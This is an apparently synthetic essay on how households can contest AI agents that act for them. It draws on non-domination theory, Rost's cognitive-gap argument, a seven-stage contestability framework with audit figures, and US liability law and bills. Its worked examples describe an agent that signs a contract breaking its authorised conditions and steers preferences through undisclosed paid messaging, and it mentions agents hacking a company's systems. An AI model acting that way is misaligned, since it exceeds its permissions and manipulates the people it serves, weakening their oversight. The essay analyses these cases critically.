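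Pettit is mainly concerned with choices that matter for living a free life, including managing one's own affairs and entering into contracts. People should be secure enough in these choices to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, but they don't need protection against trivial penalties. The household therefore needs a real way to challenge a two-year electricity contract, but not a formal process for disputing a purchase of washing powder.

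The theory doesn't condemn all interference, either. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to someone for locking the drinks cupboard. An agent that, at the user's request, teaches her to enjoy classical music does something similar, as long as she can withdraw the request.

### Whether an off switch is enough

Unlike Nora, the user can leave. If she can switch the agent off at no cost and easily find another, the provider has little power over her weekly groceries. She may lose a few euros before she notices a problem, but Pettit considers that sort of penalty trivial.

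The off switch gives her less control over the electricity contract, because switching off the agent doesn't cancel what it has already signed. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that having the final choice of whether to use something an AI system produces doesn't by itself give a person control over the actions it carries out. The switch also can't restore her earlier preferences. If she moves to another agent with the same defaults, she may hear the same case for fixed prices.

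She also has to see a reason to use the switch. Pettit notes that people can be dominated without being aware of it. A user who has come to love price certainty, and doesn't know that a supplier paid for the messages praising it, sees no reason to switch anything off.

A user who has only an off switch is therefore still partly dominated in larger decisions. If she can also choose between real alternative providers and get an independent review that can undo a contract, it is hard to say that the provider interferes at will. The second adult in the household is worse off than the user unless he has rights of his own. Either adult can withdraw the household's authorisation under its terms, but many agents recognise only the account holder.

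### Who will complain if the user is content

The agent may have shaped the standards by which the user approves its actions, but a challenge can come from people it hasn't influenced in this way, such as the second adult in the household, a supplier whose cheaper offer the agent left out, or a consumer organisation that has compared many households' contracts.

A single complaint can also be enough to start an investigation, whereas a few dissatisfied users barely change an average satisfaction score. Suppose an agent misleads 1,000 households in the same way, and each has a 0.5% chance of noticing and complaining. The provider would expect about 995 satisfied households. But if the households notice independently, the chance that at least one complains is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The other households benefit only if whoever handles the complaint checks whether they were misled too.

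But if the agent leaves every user content, none of them will complain, however many there are. Disch's requirement that people be able to object to how others represent them is of little use when nobody has an objection. The outsiders have weaknesses too. A rival supplier wants the household's business, a consumer organisation can't see private conversations, and the second adult may have heard the agent's arguments from the user.

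An outsider who challenges a contented user's contract may also be wrong about her, since she may have good reasons to value a fixed price. A reviewer who cancelled the contract for her own good would also be interfering in her choice. When the objection concerns only her own interests, a successful challenge should reopen the decision by showing her the evidence, including what the agent left out, and letting her choose again. The second adult has a stronger claim because he pays half the bill.

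Some reviews should not depend on complaints, which would help the users least likely to complain. An independent reviewer could examine a random sample of the contracts that agents have signed, and a regulator could require population tests that detect shaping.

### Whether people can judge an agent that outperforms them

People can contest what an agent did only if they can assess it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government take for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable mental abilities. The paper tests this assumption on an imagined superintelligent system that holds public authority within constitutional limits.

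Rost divides accountability into transparency, the duty to answer questions and the possibility of sanctions. In ordinary institutions, one of these can make up for weakness in another. A central bank may be opaque about its reasoning, but legislators can see whether it met its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. If an institution's abilities far exceed those of its overseers, Rost argues, all three checks weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate the institution's work. Non-domination also fails, because people can't effectively contest decisions they can't assess.

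Multiple checks catch more bad contracts when they fail independently than when they fail together. Suppose three checks each miss half of all bad contracts. If they fail independently, one bad contract in eight gets past all three, but if they all rely on the same faulty judgement, half get through.

Rost concludes that better institutions alone would not secure non-domination under such a permanent gap in ability. Political theorists would also have to work out what it means to contest an agent that vastly outperforms the people contesting it.

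Most of this doesn't apply to the household's agent. Finding a good tariff among hundreds is hard, but checking the length and exit fee of the chosen one takes a few minutes. The agent holds no public authority, and a company run by people has to answer for it. Rost also distinguishes reasoning that others can't access from reasoning that no human could follow. His example of the first is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, whose developer kept its workings a trade secret. The commissions behind an agent's advice are hidden in the same way, and a regulator with the right powers could demand to see them.

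Part of the argument still applies. If the user relies on the agent for the record of what it did, the explanation, and advice on whether to renew, the household's checks can fail together even without a superior intelligence. She can avoid this by getting the record from the supplier and asking someone else whether the result was good.

Rost also warns that a superior agent could anticipate and shape the measures people use to assess its record. An agent that shapes preferences can already do this to user satisfaction. The gap in ability may matter most for questions of taste. For example, the agent may argue for price certainty far better than either adult can argue against it, and the household can't tell from later bills who was right. Rost expects checks to start failing together wherever the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for understanding the system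 improve. A household that moves from tariffs to pensions or medical insurance would come closer to that situation.

### Connecting the complaint to the action

In 2022, Kars Alfrink and colleagues proposed a framework for "contestable AI by design". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes it as a call for systems that respond to human intervention throughout their lives, rather than only explaining decisions afterward. Before releasing the household's agent, the provider could ask people who share bills with users which decisions they would want to challenge. Users could correct and interrupt the agent while it works. After a dispute, the provider would have to change the agent as well as pay the complainant.

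Shi and DiFranzo worry that an agent can have all of these features without any of them being connected to the action in dispute. The second adult might find a complaints address, for instance, but have no way to tell the company which of its agent's thousands of actions he means. They therefore follow a single action through seven stages:

1. Permission: who authorised what.
2. Action: the step that changed something in the world.
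3. Trace: the evidence that connects the request to the result.
4. Checkpoint: the point at which someone could still have stopped it.
5. Validation: a check that is sufficiently independent of the agent.
6. Recovery: undoing the effect or compensating for it.
7. Contestation: a challenge that leads to a review and a remedy.

They also examined 63 public documents about systems that act on people's behalf, to see how many of these functions a reader could find in them. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

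| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent uses | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Contestability counted as clearly visible only if it included a way for a person to challenge an action and get a review or remedy. A feedback form was not enough. Only the framework by Alfrink and colleagues met this standard, and it isn't about a working agent. Thirty of the documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but they rarely gave those people a way to object.

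These figures cover only what the documents describe, which may differ from what happens in practice. A company may have a good complaints department that its engineering papers never mention, and a control that looks excellent in a document may not work. A research paper on how agents use web browsers also has little reason to discuss refunds. The count for contestability is low mostly because the documents were vague, since only three made its absence clear. The sample isn't representative because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and only one person did the coding.

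The audit is still useful to someone choosing an agent, who often has only the documents to go by. Judging by the audit, a provider's documents will probably explain how the agent logs its actions but not who reviews complaints, so the buyer will have to ask. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can make accountability worse if companies use them to leave users to find and prove errors after it is too late to prevent them.

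### One wrong contract, from permission to complaint

Suppose the two adults have let the agent sign any electricity contract that lasts no more than 12 months and has no exit fee. It signs a 24-month fixed tariff with a €100 exit fee, at €5 a month more than the cheapest offer that met their conditions. The user, who has heard a lot about price certainty, is pleased, but the second adult finds out about the contract from the first bill.

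| Stage | What the user needs | What the second adult needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The written conditions | The same conditions, which he also agreed to |
| Action | The moment the agent accepted the contract | A reference number for that act |
| Trace | The offers the agent rejected and what it told her about fixed prices | A notice with the contract terms, the permission the agent relied on and the company responsible |
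| Checkpoint | A stop before acceptance that shows the length and exit fee | A request for his consent to break the conditions |
| Validation | A separate check of the supplier's price sheet against the conditions | The result, and the name of anyone who overrode it |
| Recovery | Cancellation, or repayment of the exit fee | Repayment of his share of any loss |
| Contestation | An independent review with reasons | The same review, without needing her account or her agreement |

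The written conditions make this case easier than a vague instruction would have, and a check should have caught the error before the agent signed. A simple program could have compared 24 months with the limit of 12 and blocked the contract. Asking the same language model to reread its own summary would have been a weaker check, because the model might have repeated the mistake. Asking the user two days later whether she is happy with the contract is too late to serve as a checkpoint, and her answer might even ratify what the agent did.

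Consumers in the European Union usually have 14 days to withdraw from a contract made online, but the second adult may not see a bill until after that. If the price difference stays the same, keeping the contract costs the household an extra €120 over two years. Leaving after a month costs €105 (the €100 fee plus €5 already overpaid), so it saves only €15 unless the provider pays the fee. The provider should also delete any preference for fixed prices that the agent inferred from this contract, or the agent may make the same choice again.

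The two adults want different things from the review. The second adult can show that the agent broke conditions he had agreed to, so he has a good claim to his half of the loss whatever the user thinks of the tariff. The reviewer can't decide whether the household should have a fixed price. Both adults decide that after the user has seen the rejected offers and the agent's messages about price certainty. If she still wants a fixed price, they have an ordinary disagreement to settle between themselves.

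Protecting the user's privacy limits the evidence an affected person can see. Shi and DiFranzo would show him only the action that involved him, the authority claimed for it, the responsible provider and the remedy. This keeps the user's conversations private from her partner, but it also hides from him any sign that the agent talked her into the contract. An independent reviewer could read the relevant messages and tell him what they concluded without showing him the conversation.

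The seven stages also start too late for some disputes. Suppose the agent had first persuaded the user to relax the conditions, and she had talked the second adult into agreeing. The contract would have met the conditions, and the path from permission to validation would have looked sound. When an agent can shape preferences, the reviewer should therefore also ask what it told the user before she gave permission.

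### Who answers in law

The household probably has to answer to the electricity supplier for the contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that American agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the user can't easily argue that the software acted on its own. A uniform law adopted in nearly every state also allows contracts made by "electronic agents" to bind people even if no human reviewed them. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, and Baker McKenzie (2026) considers its definition of an electronic agent broad enough to include modern AI agents.

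Disputing the payment with the bank may not help, because the household received electricity. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) notes that an American consumer who calls an electronic payment unauthorised has to show that she received no benefit from it. The household's written conditions are therefore more likely to help it against the agent's provider than against the electricity supplier.

The best-known case against a company that offers an AI system to the public is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A customer relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot, and the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own answers. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had said. The household could make a similar argument if its agent had said there was no exit fee. It would have a harder case if the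 agent had praised the fixed price and never mentioned the fee.

PYMNTS reports that since January 2026, California law has stopped companies and people sued over an AI system they built, changed or used from defending themselves by blaming the system for acting on its own. A claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. For negligence, that normally means proving a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury, according to a former Federal Trade Commission official at a panel described by Keith (2026) in *Panel*. If the injury is a changed preference, both the injury and its cause would be hard to prove in any one person's case.

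If one company trained the model and another built the agent, the household may have no contract with the model developer. American product liability law lets people harmed by a defective product sue any company in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). One argument for applying it to AI is that providers can often prevent a fault more cheaply than users, who may be unable to detect or correct it. But product liability mainly covers injuries and property damage, so an overpriced tariff would probably fall outside it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the most serious gaps in liability among model developers.

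Users can face claims too. Gabison and Xian point out that a principal who carelessly chooses or supervises an agent may be liable to third parties the agent harms. The second adult could in theory bring such a claim against the user, but few people would sue their partner over €60, so he needs a way to take the matter directly to the provider.

### Terms that move the risk to customers

Companies also use contracts to decide who pays. According to Dickinson Wright, one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A small company that builds the household's agent on that provider's model may have to bear the loss, and it may have less money than the provider to pay claims.

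Such terms don't settle what the household can claim. PYMNTS quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit as saying that agreements between businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators". But the household still has to deal with the terms it accepted. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests that providers of buying agents may present themselves as independent contractors to avoid the strict duties of a legal agent. It adds that accepting some of those duties could help a provider, because customers may trust it more. Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* reviewed several agent platforms' contracts and found that most contained only standard disclaimers and few dealt with the particular risks of agents.

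Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would limit what providers can put in these terms, because its duties to users could not be waived (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Those duties include following users' instructions, avoiding foreseeable harm and keeping auditable records in real time. The draft would help the household more than most current proposals would.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

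The AI Agent Accountability Act would do little for the household, despite its promising name. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the bill on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Amazon used against Perplexity.

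Under Hawley's proposed legislation, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop either one. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote before the announcement that his legislation would also make users liable for reckless deployment.

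The bill addresses a gap, because existing hacking laws generally require intent, and a company may not have known what its agent was doing. But an agent hasn't hacked anything if it uses the user's own password to sign an unsuitable contract on a supplier's website, or if it spends months changing what she wants. If the household's agent did break into a supplier's system, the bill might raise the question of whether the user had been reckless.

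It is also not law. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal and said no federal statute specifically addressed liability for AI agents. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin have also proposed the AI LEAD Act, which covers more than hacking. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, it would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems.

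Even a clear right to sue would be worth little to one household, because a lawyer would cost more than the €120 at stake. If the same fault affected 100,000 households, they would lose €12 million together. They need a cheap place to complain, such as an ombudsman or a consumer organisation. That body must be able to combine their complaints, demand the provider's records and order repayment, even to households that never complained.
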